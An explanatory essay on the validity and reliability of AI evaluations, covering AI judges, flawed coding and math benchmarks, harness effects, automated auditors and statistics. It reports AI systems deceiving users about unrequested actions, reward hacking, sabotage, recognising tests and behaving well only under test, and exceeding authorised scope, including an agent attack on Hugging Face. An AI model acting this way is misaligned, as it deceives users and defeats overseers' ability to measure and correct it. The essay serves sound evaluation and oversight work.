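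A judge that labels conversations "deceptive" can fail in the same way. Suppose a company's assistant misreads the error codes from a bank's software and so tells users that failed transfers went through. In an audit of 1,000 conversations, the judge flags 30 in which this happened. It flags the same 30 on a second run, so it is consistent. Its instructions define deception as a false statement about an action, and all 30 conversations contain one, so it is also accurate by that definition. But an overseer who reads "3% flagged as deceptive" will probably think that the assistant lies. She may ask the developers to train it to be more honest, when the assistant needs a better way to read error codes.

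Reading the transcripts can show what behavior a label refers to in a particular case. When Anthropic examined the transcripts behind Grok 4's high score for deceiving users in Petri 2.0, it found that the model often took actions nobody had asked for and then misrepresented them when questioned. That is close to what most people mean by deception, so the label fits those conversations much better than the misread error codes.

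### How test makers support their labels

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers use to compare models. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examines how well the makers of 445 language-model benchmarks supported their claims about what the benchmarks measure. It divides a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. For GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer.

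The review began with 46,114 papers from six conferences, none later than 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model narrowed them to 522. Then 29 experts chose the final 445 and answered a list of questions about each. About 78% of the papers defined the phenomenon they tested, but almost half of those definitions were contested, as definitions of "harmlessness" tend to be. Only 53% offered evidence that the benchmark measured its phenomenon, even though the review could count an author's suggestion that the design better captured what users wanted. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

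These percentages are rough. When the experts read 46 of the papers twice, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The papers are also older than Petri, so the review doesn't show how well the makers of today's automated auditors support their labels.

The choice of tasks can make a label misleading even when the definition is good and every answer is marked correctly. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. The exam's writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on AIME problems would not predict how it handles larger numbers.

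### Comparing one test with another

Psychologists check whether two tests of the same trait rank people in much the same order (convergent validity) and whether tests of different traits agree less (discriminant validity). In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) adapted both ideas to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. They set aside four benchmarks on which the models hardly differed and four on which answer formatting distorted the rankings, then grouped the other 48 by concept, such as reasoning, refusal or bias.

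Some labels describe their benchmarks poorly. BBQ is a benchmark for social bias, and one of its items states that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might pick John, but so might a model that reasons poorly. Desai and colleagues found that models' rankings on BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with their rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with their rankings on other bias benchmarks, by an average of 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). When an overseer sees the "bias" figure improve after an upgrade, the cause may therefore be better reasoning. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model.

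Benchmarks scored by an AI judge also tended to rank models similarly, whatever their labels. In a statistical comparison that separated only judge-scored benchmarks from all others, sharing this format predicted similar rankings, but sharing a concept did not. The study doesn't establish why, but judges may reward a certain style of answer, or the open-ended questions that need a judge may test a common skill. Either way, if a dashboard shows separate judge-scored figures for honesty, refusal and bias, all three may partly reflect the same thing.

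Weak agreement between two tests does not prove that either is bad, because a label such as "bias" may cover several unrelated habits. Desai and colleagues say that many safety concepts may have several dimensions. They did not remove the effect of general ability, which can raise a model's scores on tests of different things. Some labels held up well, including that of OR-Bench, which tests for over-refusal (refusing harmless requests). Models that did better at refusing dangerous requests tended to do worse on over-refusal, so an overseer who sees only the score for refusing dangerous requests can't tell a careful model from one that refuses nearly everything.

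### Audits of coding tests

Correlations can make people doubt a test's label, but someone has to go through the test's items to find out what is wrong with it. OpenAI did this for two widely used tests of coding ability.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from open-source software projects. The model receives a description of a fault and the code from before programmers repaired it, and has to write a repair. The model passes if hidden tests succeed. Some check that the fault is gone, and others check that nothing else has broken. The tests come from the projects, whose programmers wrote them to check one particular repair.

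OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem independently, and another team checked every issue they raised. The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems, even though three experts had approved each one in 2024.

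The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that accepted only one way of writing the repair. In one case, the tests require a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentions, so a correct repair that uses another name fails. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description had left out. One description covers a single fault, but the tests check for three because the original programmers had fixed them together.

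The 82 flawed problems make up about 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved all the others and none of these would score 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so flawed tests may have accounted for most of the remaining failures. Because OpenAI audited only problems that models often failed, it was likely to find tests that reject good fixes and unlikely to find tests that accept bad ones.

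A high score may also reflect memorized solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning recalled that the real project had added it around version 4.1. To investigate the extent of the problem, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about each problem over 15 turns. Because GPT-5 could see the official solution, a second AI judge checked that it had not revealed too much in the strongest cases. All three models could reproduce official solutions or exact details of the descriptions for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given little more than a problem's identification number.

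OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter checked the 731 public tasks and models' attempts at them, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks by running tests and inspecting the code, and a researcher made the final decision. This process identified 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the total). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and their review identified 249 broken tasks (34.1%).

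Models had nevertheless reached a pass rate of 80.3%. By the engineers' count, at most 65.9% of the tasks were sound, so at least 14 points of that score came from broken tasks. By the agents' count, it was at least 7 points. Some tests were so thin that incomplete repairs passed, and a model may also guess what an over-strict test requires. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the analysis firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes to the code.

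OpenAI sells models that compete on these benchmarks, so outside checks of its findings are valuable. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong by someone who audited the whole set, estimates that 15 to 24% of tasks are unsolvable. That is lower than OpenAI's figures, perhaps because it doesn't count tasks that are too easy to pass. The research organisation Epoch AI labels the older benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

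### Wrong answers in a mathematics test

FrontierMath, which Epoch AI maintains, has a simpler scoring rule than the coding tests. The model submits a short program that returns its answer, and it gets one point if the answer is correct. The weakness is in the answer key. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported in a note on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that it believed most of these errors were real. It released a corrected version on 12 June. The change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350.

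Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an agency's summary of the update, reports that the corrections raised scores across the board but left the ranking of models broadly the same. Someone who had used the old scores to choose the better of two models would probably make the same choice now, but someone who had used them to judge how much difficult mathematics a model could do would have underestimated it considerably.

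Models taking the FrontierMath benchmark are instructed to explain their reasoning before submitting an answer, but the explanation earns no points. A model that reaches the right number by an unsound argument therefore scores as well as one with a proof. The score is better evidence that a model can find answers than that it can prove theorems.

### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules and goal the player has to work out. In September 2026 its maintainers published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the scores differ because they come from different harnesses. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and compacts long conversations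 so earlier work remains usable.

| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The choice of harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning. Astra did 34 points better with reasoning effort set to none in the Provider Adapter harness than with maximum effort in the Standard harness.

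ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same minimal conditions. The Provider Adapter harness shows how well a model does with the memory features its own developer designed for it. Comparing a score from one harness with a score from the other can mislead. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a widely published example, which TNW had also printed. It compared Astra's 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness with 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, so it was still far ahead, but by 55 points instead of 92.

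OpenAI had raised the issue in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the harness kept the model's reasoning and summarised long histories. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to interpret the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once a conversation passed 175,000 characters.

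OpenAI recommends comparing models with the settings it uses in its own products. It has a commercial interest in the higher figure, but the advice is sound for claims about those products. An overseer has to find out which settings her company uses. If its assistant discards reasoning between steps, the lower score may be the better guide to the assistant's performance, even though the same model can do much more with other settings.

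A score that understates a model's ability is especially dangerous when somebody uses it to rule out a risk. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art methods of elicitation, meaning ways of getting a model to show what it can do. The methods must minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model during the evaluation. They must also match the capabilities of people who might misuse the model and the context in which the developer expects people to use it.

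Those last two demands can require different tests. A criminal group with good engineers may build a better harness than an ordinary customer has, so one score may not cover both. The code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), applies to providers of models with systemic risk and "not AI systems". An evaluation that satisfies the code may therefore not show how the model will behave inside an assistant that a company has built from it.

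### Targets that recognise a test

Anthropic warns that many capable models can recognise tests and adjust their behaviour, so a model may act more cautiously during a test than in real use. The results can then be correct about the test but misleading about the model's behaviour in general, as an examiner's notes would be if a learner kept to the speed limit only during her driving test.

Researchers usually measure whether a target recognizes a test by looking for signs of recognition in what it writes. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic focused on cases where the target states in its reasoning that it is being tested. This method can't detect a target that notices the test but doesn't mention it. Anthropic expects more realistic scenarios to reduce unspoken recognition too, but it has no concrete evidence of how much.

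The judges' realism ratings measure how realistic the scenario is, and only indirectly whether the target recognized it as a test. In the coding audits in *Audit tools of the trade*, judges generally rated realism highly, and most scores for test recognition were at the bottom of the scale. The targets with low scores may have taken the scenarios for real work, or they may have suspected a test and never written that down.

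### Making tests harder to recognise

Following earlier work by Souly and colleagues, Anthropic distinguishes two kinds of cues that can reveal that a scenario is a test. Task-driven cues, such as unusual authority or access to secret information, are part of the situation being tested, so removing them would often remove the temptation the researcher wants to study. Environment-driven cues are avoidable mistakes, such as a user who behaves implausibly, tool results that contradict each other, or obviously planted bait.

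Petri 2.0 addresses the avoidable cues in two ways. A realism classifier, a model instructed to spot implausible behaviour, checks each of the auditor's moves before the target sees it and sends it back for a rewrite if necessary. Anthropic's staff also rewrote the seed instructions by hand. They added specific names and places, removed wording that made a lack of oversight obvious, and made opportunities for bad behaviour subtler and moved them later in the conversation.

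Anthropic tested these measures on ten target models, with two auditors and three judges. On Claude models, the classifier alone reduced stated test recognition by a median of 37.2%, the new seeds alone by 21.7%, and both together by 47.3%. These reductions are relative, so a model that had stated its suspicion in 40 conversations out of 100 would still do so in about 21 with both measures in place. The combined reduction is smaller than the sum of the separate ones, so the two measures probably remove some of the same cues.

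Rates of bad behaviour stayed broadly similar for most models, but several took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative. After reading the transcripts, Anthropic found that this was probably because the bait had become so inconspicuous that some models missed or ignored it. An overseer who saw only the lower score might mistake this for greater restraint. Making a test more realistic can therefore make it worse at measuring the behaviour in question.

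Auditors can also make scenarios more convincing by using real material. An auditor that invents a software project has to make up the files as it goes, and may contradict itself. According to *Audit tools of the trade*, Kissane and colleagues (2026) gave auditors a library of real codebases and found that realism improved. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* adds that they also supplied realistic system prompts and tools. They measured realism by win rate, the share of comparisons in which a transcript is judged the more realistic. A higher win rate shows that one set of transcripts is more convincing than another, but not that a target would mistake either for real work.

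*Audit tools of the trade* tried a simpler version, giving the auditor a single codebase for a tool that checks database scripts for security problems. It compared realism ratings, on a scale from 1 to 10, with and without the codebase for ten combinations of auditor, target and behaviour. In eight combinations, the ratings started between 7.4 and 8.7 and changed by at most 0.6 points in either direction. The other two started lower and rose more, from 6.78 to 8.27 and from 6.25 to 7.48. A codebase therefore seems to help most when the material the auditor invents is unconvincing. It can also change the behaviour that the audit finds, since judges saw less reward hacking (cheating on a task through unintended workarounds) in some combinations when the auditor had the codebase.

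The UK AI Security Institute's sabotage tests, by Kirk and colleagues (2026), use real codebases, among other measures to make them realistic, and some tests start partway through a job. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) explains that the institute cuts off artificial records of an agent sabotaging its work and asks the system being tested to continue. This measures whether the system will continue sabotage that appears to be its own. A system might do that but never start sabotage itself, so a figure labelled "sabotage" could mislead an overseer who wants to know how often the system would start it.

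*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* avoids the problem by starting with public records of harmless coding sessions, which an auditor then continues for several turns. Petri's Dish add-on gets its realism from the target's real scaffold. Dish intercepts the messages between the scaffold and the model, so the auditor still controls what the target sees.

Developers have started to use such methods for their system cards, which report how they tested a new model. Anthropic's internal auditing tools for the Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 system cards already included classifiers similar to Petri's. According to *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, the more recent Mythos 5 system card describes audits that start from selected Claude Code sessions by Anthropic staff. Real sessions supply details that an auditor would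 struggle to invent, but outsiders can't repeat these audits without Anthropic's private records.

### What behaviour under test still shows

Success in a test can show that a target has an ability, even if the target recognised the test. For example, a target that breaks into a well-protected test server is able to break into servers of that kind. Its score sets a lower bound on what it can do, unless it had memorised the solution or found a copy of it. Failure does not set an upper bound, because the target may have held back or the harness may have hampered it.

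Bad behaviour in an audit can also set a lower bound. If recognising a test only ever makes a target more cautious, the target would deceive at least as often in the same situations if it didn't recognise them as tests. Suppose the target said it suspected a test in 600 of 1,000 audited conversations, and deceived the simulated user in 6 of those (1%). In the other 400, it deceived the user 24 times (6%). The dashboard would show an overall rate of 3%, but if suspicion explains the whole difference, a target that never recognised the test would have deceived the user in about 60 of the 1,000 conversations.

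The comparison does not isolate the effect of suspicion. The scenarios that the target recognised may also have given it less reason to lie, in which case suspicion does not explain the whole difference. The target may also have had unspoken suspicions in some of the 400, in which case even 6% is too low. The assumption about caution could be wrong too, because a target that takes a scenario for a game might play along and lie more freely than it would to a real customer.

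Even when the bound holds, it applies only to the situations in the audit, and the rate among customers could be well below 3%. But a single case of deception refutes the claim that the assistant never deceives anyone, as long as it was deception and not a misread error code.

A test that gives only a lower bound on how often a model misbehaves is uninformative when the result is zero. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model will go beyond its authorised scope when a task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without OpenAI's production safeguards, did so in 48% of cases, and Astra in 0%. The 48% is good evidence that Sol would overstep in such situations. The 0% would be expected from a model that respects limits, but also from one that recognises the test and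 behaves well only while it lasts. To tell which explanation is right, an overseer would need to know how often Astra recognised the test, and whether it still kept to its scope in scenarios it took to be real.

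## Whether the tool gives the same answer twice

A tool is consistent if it tends to give the same reading for the same case. A consistent tool can still be useless, like a bathroom scale that shows 60 kg no matter who stands on it. Psychologists who design tests call consistency "reliability", and many papers on AI judges have adopted the word. A paper may therefore call a judge reliable when its experiments show only that the judge gives consistent answers.

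An overseer can test a judge's consistency by running it again on the same transcripts, giving them to another judge, changing a setting such as the wording of the instructions, or repeating the exercise months later. A judge may do well on one of these tests and badly on another. If it flags about 30 of 1,000 conversations on every run, but 50 after an engineer rewords its definition of deception, the 3% rate on the dashboard depends partly on the wording.

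### Repeats, settings and time

In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics and compared its labels with human coders' labels. Sorting a short question is easier than judging a long audit, but in both tasks a model reads a text and chooses a label.

Yorke ran one version of the prompt five times at temperature zero, the setting that makes a model's output least random. On average, two runs still disagreed on 2.78% of the labels, and 65 questions (5.4%) changed label at least once. A yes-or-no label may well be more stable than a choice among 21 topics. But if a judge of deception were equally unstable, about 28 labels in 1,000 would change from one run to the next, almost as many as the 30 flags the overseer's dashboard shows in total.

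Changing the settings made a larger difference. Yorke compared eight versions of the task, which varied, for example, in whether the prompt included worked examples, asked for reasoning first or mentioned the historical period. Their accuracy against the human coding ranged from 68.2% to 70.3%, but 291 of the 1,199 questions with complete data (24.3%) received different labels from different versions. In one question, an MP asked for help for women facing violence from their partners and described a local refuge in financial crisis. The human coders and five versions labelled it as law and crime, and the other three as social welfare.

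Some of these differences cancelled out in the totals. The same five topics were the most common under every version, but under three versions international affairs replaced government operations as the largest. That never happened in the five unchanged runs, so someone who tested the tool only by repeating it would have thought the order of the topics was stable.

A report can also leave out inconsistent cases, which can make the tool look more accurate. When Yorke kept only the questions on which all eight versions agreed, the main version's accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.0%, although no labels had changed. A vendor who drops "ambiguous" transcripts before reporting a judge's accuracy may raise the figure in the same way.

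Yorke made the five unchanged runs about five months after the main experiment, using a model name that the provider can redirect to a newer version. Some of the apparent effect of the settings may therefore come from changes over time. An overseer has the same problem when her deception figure rises between spring and autumn, because either the assistant or the judge may have changed. To separate the two, she can have the judge rescore a fixed set of old transcripts every month. If their scores move, the judge has changed.

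According to Yorke, the EU AI Act requires testing to ensure that high-risk systems perform consistently, but the relevant provision doesn't specify a measure of agreement between runs. A guide from the UK's audit offices recommends running the same prompt several times but doesn't specify a measure either.

### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of cases that two raters label the same way. It is misleading when one label is much more common than the other. If people consider 95% of conversations harmless, a judge that always answers "harmless" agrees with them 95% of the time, even if it reads none of the conversations.

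Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the sum, across all labels, of the share of cases to which one rater gives the label times the share to which the other rater gives it. The lazy judge answers "harmless" in 100% of cases and people do in 95%, so the product for "harmless" is 1 × 0.95 = 0.95. For "harmful" it is 0 × 0.05 = 0. Chance agreement is therefore 0.95, the same as the observed agreement, so kappa is 0.

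Suppose people consider 50 of 1,000 conversations harmful, and a judge flags 40 of these along with 10 harmless ones. The judge agrees with people on 980 conversations, or 98%. Chance agreement is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905, so kappa is (0.98 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about 0.79. This is just below 0.81, where "almost perfect" agreement begins on a common scale. A judge that flags nothing would have a kappa of 0, even though its raw agreement would be 95%, only three percentage points lower.

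Many studies report correlation instead, which measures whether two raters' scores rise and fall together. Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues (2025) explain in *Judge's Verdict* that this isn't enough. A judge that scores every answer 0.3 points lower than people do, on a scale from 0 to 1, could have a correlation of 0.95 with them but a kappa of only 0.45. Such a judge can still rank models correctly, but it can't support a dashboard that counts scores above a cutoff, because its lower scores put some conversations below the cutoff that people would have placed above it.

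Han and colleagues had 54 models and three people each grade the same 1,994 answers against reference answers. The people agreed with one another with an average kappa of 0.801. Of the 54 models, 36 reached a correlation of at least 0.80 with the human average, but only 27 also passed a second test, which required them to agree with the people at least about as well as the people agreed with one another. Judges of deception or sycophancy usually have no reference answer, so most of them would probably agree with people less well than these models did.

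### Judges that agree with one another

Several judges can agree because they share the same errors, so their agreement does not necessarily confirm that they are right. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, asked GPT-5.4 to analyse cases on freedom of expression from the European Court of Human Rights. In such cases, the court asks whether the state interfered with the applicant's freedom, whether the interference was lawful, whether it had a legitimate aim, and whether it was necessary in a democratic society. Three senior law students and three AI judges (GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7) compared GPT-5.4's analyses with the court's own reasoning, and rated from 1 to 5 how comprehensively GPT-5.4 had carried out each of these four steps.

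Raina and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that can handle rating scales and more than two raters. Alpha was 0.41 among the AI judges and only 0.09 among the students. But each AI judge's ratings correlated weakly with the students' average, between 0.16 and 0.33. The AI judges seem to have shared a standard that differed from the students'.

The students were more consistent than 0.09 suggests, since their ratings fell within one point of each other 87% of the time. When they only had to say whether a step was present, they agreed 97% of the time, but their kappa was 0.14. Nearly every analysis contained nearly every step, so they would have agreed about 96.5% of the time by chance, and kappa measures only how much of the remaining 3.5 points they achieved. Kappa can be low for the same reason when a behaviour is very rare, so an overseer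 should ask for the raw counts before dismissing the judge.

The same problem weakens the comparison between judges and students. If single raters have a consistency of 0.09, the average of three raters has a consistency of about 0.23 by a standard formula, and even a perfect judge would correlate with that average at only about 0.48. Some of the gap between the judges and the students is therefore noise in the students' ratings. Both groups also ranked the three prompts in the same order, so either group's ratings would have been enough to choose the best prompt.

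Yorke's experiment shows a similar pattern with more cases. All eight versions gave the same label to 908 questions, and 191 of these labels (21%) differed from the human coding. The coders may be wrong about some of them, but an overseer who took unanimity as proof would have accepted all 191 without checking. The eight versions also all used GPT-4o, so they were hardly independent.

### How often people check judges in medicine

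*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) covers 49 studies that used AI judges on medical text. Thirteen of them (26.5%) involved no human experts in validation, and the median number of experts in the other 36 was three. Three studies tested whether the order of the answers affected the judge's verdict, and none tested whether its verdicts stayed stable over time.

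When researchers do compare LLM judges with experts, the two often agree well. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies and collected agreement figures from some of them.

| Measure | Studies compared | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 13 | 0.66 to 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Cohen's kappa | 10 | 0.59 to 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Correlation | 13 | 0.40 to 0.94 | 0.69 |

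These medians come from different tasks and mostly from different studies, so an overseer can't convert one into another. One study reported both raw agreement (0.80) and kappa (0.59) for the same data. Another judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time, and its developers could truthfully have advertised either number.

Agreement can also fall sharply when the material changes. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a kappa of 0.78 when it validated medical concepts in their original form, but 0.24 after the researchers altered them.

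Sometimes experts disagree too much with each other for an AI judge to match them closely. In MedHELM, one of the benchmarks covered by the review of 49 studies, a panel of AI judges scored 0.47 for agreement with clinicians, on a scale where 1 is perfect, while the clinicians scored 0.43 for agreement with each other. A company that required 0.8 from a judge on such a task would be asking it to match a consensus that the clinicians do not have.

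### Statistics that need no human labels

Classical test theory, the branch of psychology that deals with the quality of exams and questionnaires, offers several statistics that might certify an LLM judge without expensive expert labels. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows that some of them mainly describe the material the judge scored.

One of these statistics, KR-20, is high when answers that satisfy one yes-or-no item on a test tend to satisfy the others too. Zhu constructed 210 short answers to science questions, each with a checklist of ten claims that it might contain. Zhu had chosen which claims to put in each answer, so the correct verdicts were certain. Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged the answers, and its output was usable for 180 of them. KR-20 was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones. The judge's 0.52 is therefore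 not evidence that it was mediocre, since a scorer that made no mistakes would have got almost the same value.

The KR-20 value comes almost entirely from the checklist. For *K* items with an average correlation of *r*, a standard version of the coefficient is *Kr* / (1 + (*K* − 1)*r*). This gives 0.52 for ten items with an average correlation of 0.098, as in Zhu's correct verdicts. In simulations, Zhu kept the judge's error rate at 4.72% and varied only how much the answers differed in quality. KR-20 rose from 0.01 when the answers were all about equally good to 0.68 when they differed widely.

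Two other statistics look like the probability that a judge's pass or fail verdict is correct. The scorer that never makes a mistake has an accuracy of 1, but it got 0.54 to 0.68 on one statistic and 0.75 to 0.85 on the other. Zhu recommends computing any such statistic on correct verdicts as well, so that readers can see what a perfect scorer would get. Repeating one prompt measures only the randomness in the model's output, so an overseer who wants to know whether a judge's decisions depend on the wording of its instructions has to vary the wording.

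### What an auditor reads before the audit

An automated auditor's own choices also make its results inconsistent. *Audit tools of the trade* tested this by changing what Petri's auditor could read before and during an audit.

The experiment covered three kinds of misbehaviour by coding agents. Harmful compliance means following harmful instructions hidden among ordinary tasks. Sycophancy means endorsing a faulty code change because the user insists. Reward hacking means making a project's checks pass without doing the work. GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 each audited Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, which made four pairs. Each auditor had up to 60 turns. Three other models scored every transcript from 1 to 10, and the researchers averaged their scores.

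All auditors received the same instructions, but their materials varied. Some received nothing extra, some could browse a real codebase, and others could read transcripts of the target's earlier work on a related benchmark and the abstract of the paper that introduced the benchmark. The researchers ran 20 audits for nearly every combination of pair, behaviour and material. The table gives the mean scores for reward hacking.

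| Auditor and target | Nothing extra | Codebase | Transcripts and abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol auditing DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol auditing Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 auditing DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.5 auditing Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

The codebase lowered the scores in both pairs where they had room to fall, and the transcripts and abstract raised them in all four pairs. The three judges agreed moderately well on the behaviour scores (an alpha of 0.63 to 0.75), and all three scored every condition, so disagreement among them can't explain differences this large.

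In a follow-up experiment, giving auditors only the abstract raised scores almost as much as giving them the transcripts. This makes it doubtful that the auditors had relied on the transcripts to find the target's weak spots, although the transcripts still seemed to add something, particularly against Grok 4.5. The abstract describes tasks whose tests contradict their instructions, so an agent can pass only by cheating. An auditor that reads this may simply reuse the idea to set a trap.

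The researchers then repeated the experiment with Kissane and colleagues' library of codebases and five of their seed instructions, which describe reward hacking in different words. Codebases again lowered the scores in three of the four pairs, but the effect of the transcripts disappeared. On a yes-or-no scale, neither effect was statistically significant, perhaps because the scale is too coarse to detect them.

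For the other two behaviours, the materials had no consistent effect across pairs, though some pairs' scores changed considerably. With GPT-5.6 Sol as auditor, a codebase lowered DeepSeek's sycophancy score from 5.7 to 4.1 and raised Grok's from 3.4 to 5.0. The harmful-compliance results cover only Grok's audits, because a safeguard blocked GPT-5.6 Sol from auditing this behaviour unless it had the codebase.

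These results show that a claim such as "the model reward-hacks at rate *x*" is incomplete without a description of how the rate was measured. Grok 4.5 scored anywhere from 1.3 to 9.1 for the same described behaviour, depending on who audited it and what the auditor had read. Nobody has a way to convert one auditor's scores into another's, so an overseer needs to know the auditor, its instructions, its materials and the judges. She also needs to know the cutoff score for counting behaviour as reward hacking, because a mean score alone doesn't give a rate.

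Comparing two targets under identical conditions helps, but not always. With Grok as auditor and nothing extra provided, Grok as a target scored 0.9 points higher than DeepSeek. With the codebase provided, it scored 0.5 points lower, although that gap is small enough to be chance.

It is also unclear which score an overseer should prefer. *Audit tools of the trade* offers two explanations for why the codebase lowers the score. The codebase may confine the auditor to a scenario that gives the target little incentive to cheat, so that the low score misses a tendency a less constrained auditor would have found. Or the target may cheat less when the work looks real, which would make the low score a better guide to how it behaves in real use.

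### Sampling error

Even with every setting fixed, a second batch of 1,000 conversations would probably not contain exactly 30 flagged ones. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If somebody drew many batches and calculated a 95% interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

For a rate *p* among *n* independent conversations, the standard error is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, and the interval extends about two standard errors either way. With *p* = 0.03 and *n* = 1,000, the standard error is about half a percentage point, so the interval runs from roughly 2% to 4%. To halve its width, the overseer would need four times as many conversations. If the tool flags 3 of 100 conversations, the rate is still 3%, but a version of the formula suited to small counts gives an interval from about 1% to 8.5%.

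Confidence intervals can prevent an overseer from reading too much into a change. Suppose a new version of the assistant has 20 flagged conversations in 1,000, compared with 30 in 1,000 for the old one. The dashboard would show a fall of a third, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a fall of 2.4 percentage points to a rise of 0.4, so the new version may be no better.

The formula assumes that conversations are independent, but in audits they rarely are, because many start from the same seed instruction. In Zhu's data, the judge made 85 errors in 1,800 verdicts. Treating the verdicts as independent gives an interval for its error rate of about 3.7% to 5.7%. But the errors clustered by question, and accounting for this gives an interval of 2.6% to 6.9%, more than twice as wide.

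The overseer can estimate the effect on her own figure. If each seed produces *m* conversations, and conversations from the same seed have a correlation of *r*, the standard error is multiplied by the square root of 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. If her 1,000 conversations came from 50 seeds, 20 from each, with a correlation of 0.2, the standard error more than doubles, and the interval around 3% widens to between 0.7% and 5.3%. She would learn more from new seeds than from more conversations with the same 50, which would narrow the interval only a little.

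A confidence interval accounts only for random sampling variation, not for the judge's mistakes, which need a separate correction, or for the choice of auditor and materials. When Grok 4.5 audited itself with no extra materials, the mean reward-hacking score was 4.8, with a 95% interval from 3.7 to 5.9. The scores with the codebase (1.3) and with the transcripts (9.1) lie far outside that interval. Running more audits with the same set-up would have narrowed the interval around 4.8 without bringing it closer to either score. *Audit tools of the trade* suggests trying several auditor models in a pilot before the main audit. An overseer with the pilot results can report the spread between auditors next to the interval. If the spread is larger than the interval, it is a better measure of how far she can trust the score.

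## How often the tool is wrong

A judge can be wrong by missing deception or by flagging an honest conversation. The detection rate is the share of deceptive conversations that it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of honest conversations that it flags. Medical statisticians call the detection rate "sensitivity" and one minus the false-alarm rate "specificity". A dashboard that shows only the share of all conversations flagged doesn't give either rate.

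### From the flagged share to the true share

The flagged conversations are a mixture of real cases and false alarms:

flagged share = true share × detection rate + (1 − true share) × false-alarm rate

Solving this for the true share gives:

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for scores from AI judges.

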